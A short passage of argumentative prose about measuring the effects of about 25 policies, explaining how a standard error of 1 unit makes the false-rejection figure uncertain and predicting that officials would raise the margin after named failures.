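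But one in ten is only about 25 policies. If researchers measure each effect with a standard error of 5 units, the average for all 25 has a standard error of 1 unit, seven times the gain they are looking for. The published figure for false rejections would be very uncertain for decades, while every failed policy would have a name and identifiable victims. Officials would probably respond to the failures and raise the margin anyway.
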